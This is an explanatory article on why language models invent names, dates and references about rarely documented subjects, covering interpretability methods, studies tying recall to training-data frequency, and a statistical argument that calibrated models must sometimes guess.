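# Why Language Models Invent Details About Rare Subjects, and What Interpretability Shows

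## What does it mean for a language model to invent a detail?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They are usually right about well-documented subjects, but when the subject is obscure they often state false names, dates, titles and numbers just as fluently. These errors are commonly called hallucinations. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network, has begun to explain where some of them come from.

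Suppose a language model is asked what year a chess player was born. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was born in 1963, and many web pages give the date. A more obscure player might have entered a few regional tournaments in the 1950s and appear in three of the model's training documents, none of which gives a date of birth. For both players, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a sentence ending "was born in", rather than looking up the year in a table. The figures below are made up to show the shapes of the two probability distributions.

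| Kasparov: candidate year | Probability | Obscure player: candidate year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 96% | 1924 | 6% |
| 1962 | 1% | 1921 | 5% |
| 1964 | 1% | 1927 | 5% |
| all other years | 2% | all other years | 84% |

The model has some information about the second player's birth year. Someone who played in the 1950s was probably born between 1910 and 1935, so the probability spreads over those years and hardly touches 1850 or 1990, but no single year stands out. The program then draws a year at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The reader sees a four-digit year for both players and can't tell that one of them came from a flat distribution. Always choosing the most likely year would not help much, since that year, 1924, has only a 6% chance.

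Real models behave like this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation each gave a different wrong one, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001. Newer models still invent details. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB.

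### Invented details and other errors

An invented detail is a specific attribute, such as a name, date, title or number, that a model states even though it is false or has no basis in what the model learned. A long-tail fact is one that appears in very few training documents, and models recall such facts much less reliably than common ones. A low-support detail is one for which the training data contains little or no evidence, whether or not it is true.

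A guess is sometimes right by chance. If the obscure player was born in 1924, the model will guess that year about one time in seventeen, and anyone who checks the answer against a reference book will mark it correct. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore judge answers in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, by whether they agree with the training data or the user's input, and accept that a hallucinated statement can be true. This definition is cleaner than "false statement" but harder to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. Most experiments grade answers against the truth instead, so some of the answers they count as correct are lucky guesses.

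Models' wrong answers are also a mixture of recall and invention. Suppose an old tournament book misprinted the player's year of birth as 1942 and dozens of websites copied it. A model that answers 1942 has accurately recalled an error in its training data. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is wrong after the 2024 Paris games, but the model has made nothing up. In the laboratory, copied errors tend to be recognizable because the model repeats them consistently, whereas its guesses vary from one attempt to the next.

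A model makes a different kind of error when it contradicts a document the user supplied. If the document says the Olympics took place in Cape Town, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, then "Paris" is the wrong answer even though it is true. Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination. They call a hallucination extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data and the supplied text can neither confirm nor refute it. Invented details about rare subjects are extrinsic hallucinations.

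An invented detail is not a lie either. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, and they check for consistency by asking a neutral question three times. By this measure, a model that gives three different birth years has no belief about the birth year, so it is not lying when it gives one.

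Researchers do not distinguish these cases well. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

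Even the more careful word "confabulation" has two meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if the model gets the question wrong, without expressing doubt, under every rewording and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion and conclude that the model had access to the knowledge. By their definition, the sotorasib error is a semantic illusion.

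Luck can also make the second test give the wrong result. A model guessing the year with a 5% chance of being right on each of ten independent attempts will produce the right year at least once about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend settings that strongly favour the most probable word, which should reduce the problem, though rewording the prompt can still change which of several almost equally probable years ranks first.

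### How a transformer produces the next word

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (A year may take more than one token, a complication that the table above ignores.) The probability of a whole text is a product of predictions, each of which depends on everything before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, so that the model assigns high probability to the texts in the training data. To write, the model predicts one token, the program appends it, and the process repeats with the longer text. Once the text ends with "was born in" and a year should follow, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must still add up to 100%. Some token will be picked, and it will most likely look like a year. The model could have avoided this by starting to write "I don't know"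 a few tokens earlier, but training encourages guessing.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the description of them that most interpretability work now uses. Each token begins as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it:

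x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It does no computation itself, but later layers can use what earlier ones added.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head calculates how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, passes it through a matrix and adds the result to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a kind of memory in which one matrix holds patterns to match against the incoming vector, and each match adds a corresponding stored vector to the stream.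 Much of a model's factual knowledge is stored in these layers. In the sentence about Kasparov, the MLP layers can add facts about him at the position of his name, and an attention head at the word "in" can then retrieve the relevant ones.

After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function makes them into probabilities:

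pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. In the made-up example, 1963 scores about 4.6 points higher than 1962 for Kasparov, while 1924 scores less than 0.2 points higher than 1921 for the obscure player. A small change anywhere in the network could alter the answer for the obscure player.

### Base models and chat models

Training on raw text, or pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question about a chess player, it may answer, or it may continue the text as a quiz by adding four more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of its output. This second stage, post-training, produces the chat model that the public uses, which answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes replies "I don't know".

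Base models and chat models differ in how far their probabilities can be trusted. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. In a calibrated model, about 6% of the statements given a probability of 6% are true, so the flat distribution for the obscure player fairly reflects how little information the model has. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect this in the 2026 paper, because a model that declines to answer where the base model would have guessed has moved away from the distribution it learned in pretraining. A finding about the internal workings of a base model may therefore not hold for the chat model made from it, especially if the finding concerns refusals.

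### Tools for looking inside

A network's activations are the vectors it computes on the way to its output. Some research tools only read them, and others change them so that researchers can see what happens.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. The result is a list of favoured words at each layer, which can show 1963 rising to the top or several years remaining about equally favoured to the end. On some models the intermediate lists make little sense. The lens also misses what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review, calls indirect effects, meaning information that later layers use but that does not yet favour any particular word.

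A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model's next answer will be wrong. Training the probe does not change the model. Ferrando and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels. The model may not use the information the probe detects, and a powerful probe may have learned the task by itself.

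Researchers usually grade probes and other detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a random wrong item above a random right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. AUC doesn't reflect how common errors are. A detector with an AUC of about 0.9 might catch 80% of wrong details and falsely flag 15% of right ones. In a text with 100 wrong details and 1,900 right ones, it would flag 80 wrong details and 285 right ones.

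Sparse autoencoders deal with a different difficulty. A network seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, so a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector x as a combination of many components, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector and h lists the strengths of the latents. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate and the second keeps most latents silent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, which is again correlation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, add that nothing guarantees that the concept one is looking for will have a latent at all.

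To show that part of a network causes an answer, researchers have to interfere with that part. Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run. For example, researchers could save the vector at the end of Kasparov's name and insert it at the end of the obscure player's name. If the answer changes to 1963, the inserted vector carried what the model needed to produce that year. If the answer does not change, the result is harder to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for the interference. Patches made of zeros or random noise can also push the network into states that never occur in normal use.

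Steering adds a chosen direction u to the residual stream, x ← x + αu, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting a direction for positive sentiment was enough to make a model write negative text. This is also a causal test, but it shows only that steering along the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. Testing whether the model relies on that direction without steering requires a further experiment that removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

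## How closely does recall follow the number of times a fact appears in training data?

Web text covers some subjects far more than others. In the training data of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, according to Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. Most people, books and villages are much less famous than Luxembourg. Such frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to 1/k^α. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated α at 1.23 for academic subjects by counting the papers on each. At that value, the thousandth most common subject has about 1/4,900 as many papers as the most common one.

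In almost every experiment on this question, models recall facts about common subjects better than facts about rare ones. The strength of the link depends on what the researchers count, and the most striking counterexample, a 2026 study of medical codes, was probably based on the wrong count.

### Counting the documents that could teach a fact

Much later work builds on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took questions from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and found each question's relevant document count, the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the attribute. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A plain text search would miss pages that call him Alighieri and would pick up people named Florence,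 so they used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. The linker took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

A page can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. The researchers checked how often this happens by reading one relevant document for each of 300 randomly chosen TriviaQA questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained useful but incomplete information. A fact with 30 relevant documents may therefore have only ten that state it. Such noise in the counts usually weakens a measured relationship with recall rather than creating one.

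They then tested two families of base models with public training data: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters (weights), and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt gave four example questions with answers before the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. BLOOM-176B got 25% of the TriviaQA questions right at about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at about 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents would add about three. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M. The pattern was the same for GPT-Neo and for the Natural Questions set.

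Counting only the documents that mention the subject, or only those that mention the answer, is much easier, and across all questions both counts also rise with accuracy. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. The simpler counts had tracked accuracy only because famous names tend to appear alongside other famous names. A famous subject can therefore have long-tail facts, such as the name of Garry Kasparov's dentist, that a model won't learn from millions of pages about the subject.

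The exact name used in the question also makes some difference. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears under any name from how often the particular name in the question appears. In the open model Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with both, but more strongly with how often the person or thing appeared under any name.

### Is frequency the cause?

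Models probably do worse on rare facts because they fail to recall them, not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with Natural Questions items that five annotators had each answered, grading one annotator's answer against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of what the models did. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models had to answer from memory. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo the right Wikipedia paragraph, its accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and it too did better on rare facts than on common ones.

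The same team also changed the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. Then they grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, but about the same on questions that had had few.

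This is good evidence that having many relevant documents causes good recall, but it shows little about facts that were rare from the start. The first model already got most of those wrong. If it had answered, say, five out of a hundred correctly, the second model could have lost at most five, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. The experiment therefore can't show how much eight relevant documents contribute to recall of a fact. Testing that would mean adding documents instead of removing them.

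Chan and colleagues manipulated frequency differently. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on ordinary text mixed with practice sentences saying which of two countries is larger. Some models saw countries at their natural frequencies, while others saw text the researchers had sampled so that all countries appeared about equally often. The models that saw natural frequencies went through an early phase of picking whichever country they had seen more often. Asked about France and Brazil, a model in this phase would pick France, which is mentioned about three times as often in the OLMo-2 data but has less than a tenth of the area. When countries appeared about equally often in both the ordinary text and the practice sentences, this phase nearly vanished, and the models learned to compare areas sooner.

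The preference for familiar names faded during training, but even late in training the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters went through the phases in the same order, although not every phase appeared in every task. Frequency therefore influences both whether a model gives a wrong answer and which wrong answer it gives.

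### Popular subjects and guessable answers

When training data is secret, researchers need a substitute for document counts. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from a public database of facts, covering 16 relations such as occupation, director and country. They tested ten models, and the strongest was a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003.

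Models answered questions about popular subjects more accurately for almost every relation, and accuracy followed popularity more closely in larger models. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models had learned more about popular subjects but hardly anything more about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, a 20-billion-parameter model 16% and davinci-003 19%.

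Even these low scores probably overstate what the models recall, because some answers can be guessed. For the country relation, accuracy was high and did not depend on popularity, since a name often suggests the country. A model can correctly place a village with a Polish-looking name in Poland even if the village never appeared in its training data. For colours, models tended to answer red, the most common one. Directors and authors are much harder to guess from a title, and the larger models' accuracy on these was lower and followed popularity closely.

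If models fail on rare subjects because they saw too little text about them in training, supplying relevant text should help most with those subjects, and it did. Mallen and colleagues added one paragraph from Wikipedia, found by an automatic search, to each question. With this help, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat an unaided davinci-003 on the 4,000 least popular questions. When davinci-003 was given the paragraph too, 17% of all its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases that improved, but in only 14% of those that got worse.

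The harm was mostly to questions about popular subjects, which the model could already answer. The researchers therefore looked up only subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each relation. The best version of this scheme answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. This result confirms in practice that page views predict recall. But page views measure only the subject's popularity, so they can't be used to distinguish a well-known fact about a film from an obscure one.

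### Invented references

Academic references make a useful test because each one contains several details that anyone can check. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were entirely correct, 68 were to real papers but had mistakes in the details, and 17 were to papers that did not exist. In a separate trial on a marketing topic, the model invented a paper by combining the names of real researchers, a real journal and part of a real title with made-up page numbers.

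Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in the training data. Among 81 of the papers that exist, the logarithm of the citation count correlated at 0.75 with how closely the model's reference matched the real one. The midpoint of the rise in a fitted curve was at around 90 citations, and from roughly 1,250 upwards the model reproduced references almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced all twelve author names for the Vision Transformer paper, which has more than 75,000 citations.

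In the same paper, references above the median of 818 citations also scored much higher for accuracy than those below it (1.25 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the averages are arithmetically possible only if they include the 17 invented references. Invented papers have no citations, so they presumably fell into the low group and lowered its average by definition. The correlation among real papers avoids this problem, but it covers only papers that the model mentioned, which are probably ones it could recall relatively well.

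A longer analysis of the same 100 references, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), examined the 68 partly wrong ones field by field. Titles and first authors improved first as citations rose. Co-authors and journal names were nearly always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people name a paper's title and lead author in blog posts and lectures, but hardly anyone gives the volume number outside a reference list. This fits the finding about Dante and Florence, since each attribute has its own count and the page number of a much-cited paper can still be rarely stated.

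The year of publication showed no relationship with citations (r = 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model picks a plausible year from the period when research on the topic was busiest, as with the obscure chess player's year of birth. However, the calculation covers only references that contain at least one mistake. It therefore excludes famous papers that the model reproduced perfectly, which are the ones most likely to have shown a relationship.

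The model sometimes made mistakes even about famous papers. The most cited paper with an error, on a kind of image-generating network, had 19,612 citations. The model gave the right authors but added a subtitle that belongs to neither of the two similarly named papers by the same lead author. It seems to have blended several common items because they were so alike.

Smith and colleagues ran a much larger test of the same kind. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of papers to niches with fewer than 50. An automated system checked nearly 9,000 references and scored each from 0 to 1. For 16 of the models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

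quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The numbers a, b and c come from the fit. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In the steep part of the curve, a Llama model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher in quality, while a topic with ten times as many papers scored about 0.08 higher. The researchers recognise that the number of papers on a topic is a crude measure of frequency, because most new papers in a growing field add things to remember and do little to repeat the old ones. The figure of 0.08 therefore probably understates how much repetition improves recall of a single paper, and the comparison may exaggerate the importance of size relative to frequency.

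They also offer an explanation for the shape of the curve. A network with more facts to store than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, so recalling one fact picks up interference from others. The more often a fact appears in training, the stronger its signal. The directions overlap less in a larger network, because two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N. The model recalls the fact when the signal exceeds the interference. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

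### How many repetitions does a fact need?

With real text, nobody knows exactly how often a fact appeared in a model's training data or in what form. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which a program used to write short biographies. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, trained them further on questions and answers about half the people, and then tested them with questions about the other half.

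Repetition alone was not enough. When each person had a single biography with fixed wording, the models learned to recite it but could rarely answer questions about it, and neither longer training nor a larger model helped. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports that 9.7% of answers were correct with one biography per person, and 96.6% with five that varied in wording and sentence order. A hundred copies of one press release may therefore teach a model less than five independent articles would, even though the relevant document count includes every copy.

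The models also got much better at answering questions about people with only one biography when other people, whom the researchers called celebrities, had several. Training on common facts can therefore help a model recall rare facts of the same type.

In a later paper of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) asked how much knowledge a model can store. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely outcomes. A birth date drawn from their 67,200 possible dates contains about 16 bits, and a person's attributes together contain 47.6. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit at 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the researchers estimate English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain combined.

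So lack of room does not explain why much larger models miss facts that are on Wikipedia. A further experiment suggests that the mix of training text might. The researchers kept the useful biographies at 100 exposures each but filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of people drawn from another 100 million, most of whom appeared about once or not at all. The models learned next to nothing about these people. They also stored about 20 times less from the useful biographies, even though they had seen them as often as before. Raising the exposures of the useful biographies to 300 cut the loss to a factor of three, and raising them to 1,000 cut it to 1.3.

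When the other seven-eighths consisted of 1,000 people whose details appeared repeatedly, the loss disappeared. The loss therefore comes from a mass of one-off facts, which are common in the long tail of the web. Marking the useful biographies with a special token at the start reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The researchers compare this token to a domain name like wikipedia.org, which signals to a model that the text after it is worth learning.

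These experiments trained models of at most half a billion parameters on very uniform text, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial models. The number of exposures also differs from the number of relevant documents. If a third of relevant documents state the fact, as in the TriviaQA sample, 100 exposures correspond to around 300 relevant documents.

A likely reason why many repetitions are necessary is that models forget. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers slipped fictional facts into a model's training data and followed the probability that the model gave them. Each encounter raised the probability a little, and the gain then faded unless the fact came up again. A fact with three documents, scattered across months of training, may have faded each time before the next one arrived. (The share of facts that appear exactly once, known as the singleton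 rate, plays a part in the theory of guessing that the next section describes.)

### Why medical codes seem to be an exception

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each disease, finding and procedure an identifying number. It asked the models for the codes of phrases marked in hospital discharge summaries. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they supplied did not exist in the US edition of the catalogue. The correlation between frequency and invention was −0.04, which means that the models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, but the effect was too small to make frequency a useful predictor.

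The frequencies came from 100,000 discharge summaries, to which a commercial program had attached the codes. They measure how often hospital staff mention a concept, which can be very different from how often its code appears next to its name in the models' training data. The phrases for which the models invented the most codes were mainly abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV and RDW. These are common in hospital notes, but a doctor writing "MCV" has no reason to add its SNOMED code.

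Born and colleagues' count is like counting mentions of Dante whether or not Florence appears with him. Kandpal and colleagues had found that a count of the subject alone does not predict accuracy when subject and attribute rarely appear together. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero if most SNOMED codes rarely appear in print beside their names. Nobody has confirmed that they do, because that would require access to the training data of three commercial models.

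The choice of statistic may also have weakened the correlation. The other studies related accuracy to the logarithm of frequency, whereas the medical paper describes a correlation with frequency itself. The difference can be large when a few items are far more common than the rest. For example, a catalogue might contain 100,000 codes that occur once each, 10,000 that occur ten times, 1,000 that occur a hundred times, and so on up to a single code that occurs 100,000 times. If the rate of invention fell by exactly ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in frequency, its correlation with the logarithm of frequency would be −1, but its correlation with frequency itself would be only −0.12.

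The study also counts a code as a hallucination only if the code does not exist, so it leaves out real codes for the wrong disease, which are most of the mistakes. With Claude Opus 4.6, about 14% of the codes did not exist, while another 41% were real codes that disagreed with the reference answers. Some of those disagreements may not be mistakes, because the reference answers come partly from a program made by the authors' company, which sells a competing system. Frequency might well predict real but wrong codes better than nonexistent ones.

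Another result in the paper points towards the usual pattern. The models invented codes slightly more often for very specific concepts than for general ones, with a correlation of 0.09. The paper suggests that general codes appear more often in training data. The effect is small, and specificity is another indirect measure of frequency. The study leaves open whether medical codes are a real exception. A better test would be to count how often codes appear next to their names in an open training set.

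### Would larger models learn the rare facts?

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. They plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). If extended, the line would reach human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵. The estimates also varied across model families and question sets, as one would expect from extending such a slowly rising line so far beyond the data.

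The quintillion-parameter extrapolation shows how slowly BLOOM would gain rare facts if developers made it larger and changed nothing else. Storing the facts wouldn't require that many parameters. At 2 bits each, they would hold more than a hundred million times the 14 billion bits that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate would more than cover Wikipedia and the textbooks. BLOOM went through its training data only a limited number of times, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest repeating the data more often or adjusting the training objective to favour facts. They expected less from collecting more text. Five times as much data would bring only small gains, and different collections tend to be rich and poor in the same facts. Across the five collections they examined, the rank correlations between relevant document counts ran from 0.87 to 0.97.

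Mallen and colleagues were more pessimistic about model size, since the larger models they tested hardly improved on the least popular subjects. The disagreement may come from different definitions of "rare". A fact with 80 relevant documents counts as rare in the first study but could concern a fairly popular subject in the second. Mallen and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier work found large benefits from size because its questions were mostly about popular subjects.

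Newer tests don't settle how closely recall follows document count, because their makers chose questions for difficulty instead. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short questions for models to answer without a search tool. When it was released in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, ahead of the newer GPT-5, so a newer model did not automatically recall more. The recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with questions that many users had shown interest in and keeps the ones that models find hard. All its answers are in Wikipedia, so each fact probably appeared in a model's training data at least once, and neither the subjects nor the facts are necessarily rare.

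*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also selects questions that challenge current models, but it subtracts marks for wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer half the questions correctly. On the other half, one always guesses wrongly, while the other declines four-fifths of the questions and answers the rest wrongly. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but their hallucination rates are 100% and 20%. A developer can therefore reduce invented details without teaching the model new facts.

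A high score on any of these tests would show that a model recalls facts that earlier models failed to recall. Comparing the score with the BLOOM line would also require the relevant document count for every question, which takes a model whose training data is open to inspection, such as OLMo-2.

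## Why does a model guess when it has too little to go on?

A shortage of training documents explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it states a false one instead of writing "I don't know". Part of the reason is that a base model imitates text in which people state birthdays and hardly ever say they don't know them, so it also states birthdays, even for people it never read about. Post-training could change this, but developers judge their models by tests on which a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

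### Estimating what the training data leaves out

Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements of the form "X's birthday is D" at random from everything people write about birthdays. Einstein appears many times, and 150 people appear exactly once. How likely is the next statement drawn to be about someone who hasn't appeared yet?

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once, here 15%. It estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone not yet in the collection. It works because we can remove any one statement and treat it as the next draw. Its subject is missing from the other 999 only if that person appeared once, which is true of 150 of the 1,000 statements.

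The probability being estimated is called the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues (2025) quote a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the estimate is within about 19 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 examples and within 0.6 points for a million.

### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) turned this estimate into a lower bound on how often a base model states falsehoods. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every document contains at most one piece of information, all the training data is true, and the model writes without a prompt. The information is arbitrary, such as the fact that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. There is no rule for working out which unseen sentences like this are true, so the proof treats them all as equally likely to be true.

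With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, they prove that

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and m is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Suppose 15% of what people write concerns facts that the training data lacks. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for statements it has not seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods.

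Calibration here applies to whole pieces of information. Statements that the model gives a certain probability must each make up, on average, that share of real text. Word-by-word calibration would not be enough, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word and mostly produce gibberish.

The 2025 paper adds questions and "I don't know" replies. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of equally likely candidates, independently of every other question. Kasparov's birthday is then no help with anyone else's. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

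error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof compares a model's error rate in writing statements with its error rate in judging them. The judging task is to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. Any language model can do this by accepting a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above one divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. If a person's birthday is not in the training data, it had no influence on the model, so the proof can treat it as if it were chosen at random after training. The model then judges dates for that person no better than a coin toss. If such people account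 for 15% of questions, the model misjudges at least about 7.5% of the statements and therefore gets at least about 15% of its answers wrong.

So a singleton rate of 15% implies that a calibrated base model that always answers will be wrong about 15% of the time, if questions come up as often as they do in the training text. This figure leaves out the correction terms. The first, 2/364, is only half a percentage point. The second is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, when N is 1,000, so the formal bound guarantees nothing with so few examples. The second term shrinks to 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. With a billion examples and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate would be about 14%, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate in that case would be at most about 15%, so the best a calibrated model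 can do is close to the guaranteed minimum.

The 15% is a share of examples, not of people. If the other 850 statements were about 50 celebrities, the data would name 200 people, and three-quarters of them would appear only once. The ideal learner in the proof memorizes all 200 birthdays, including those that appear once, and errs only on people who aren't in the data. We can estimate how many such people there are from the number who appear once.

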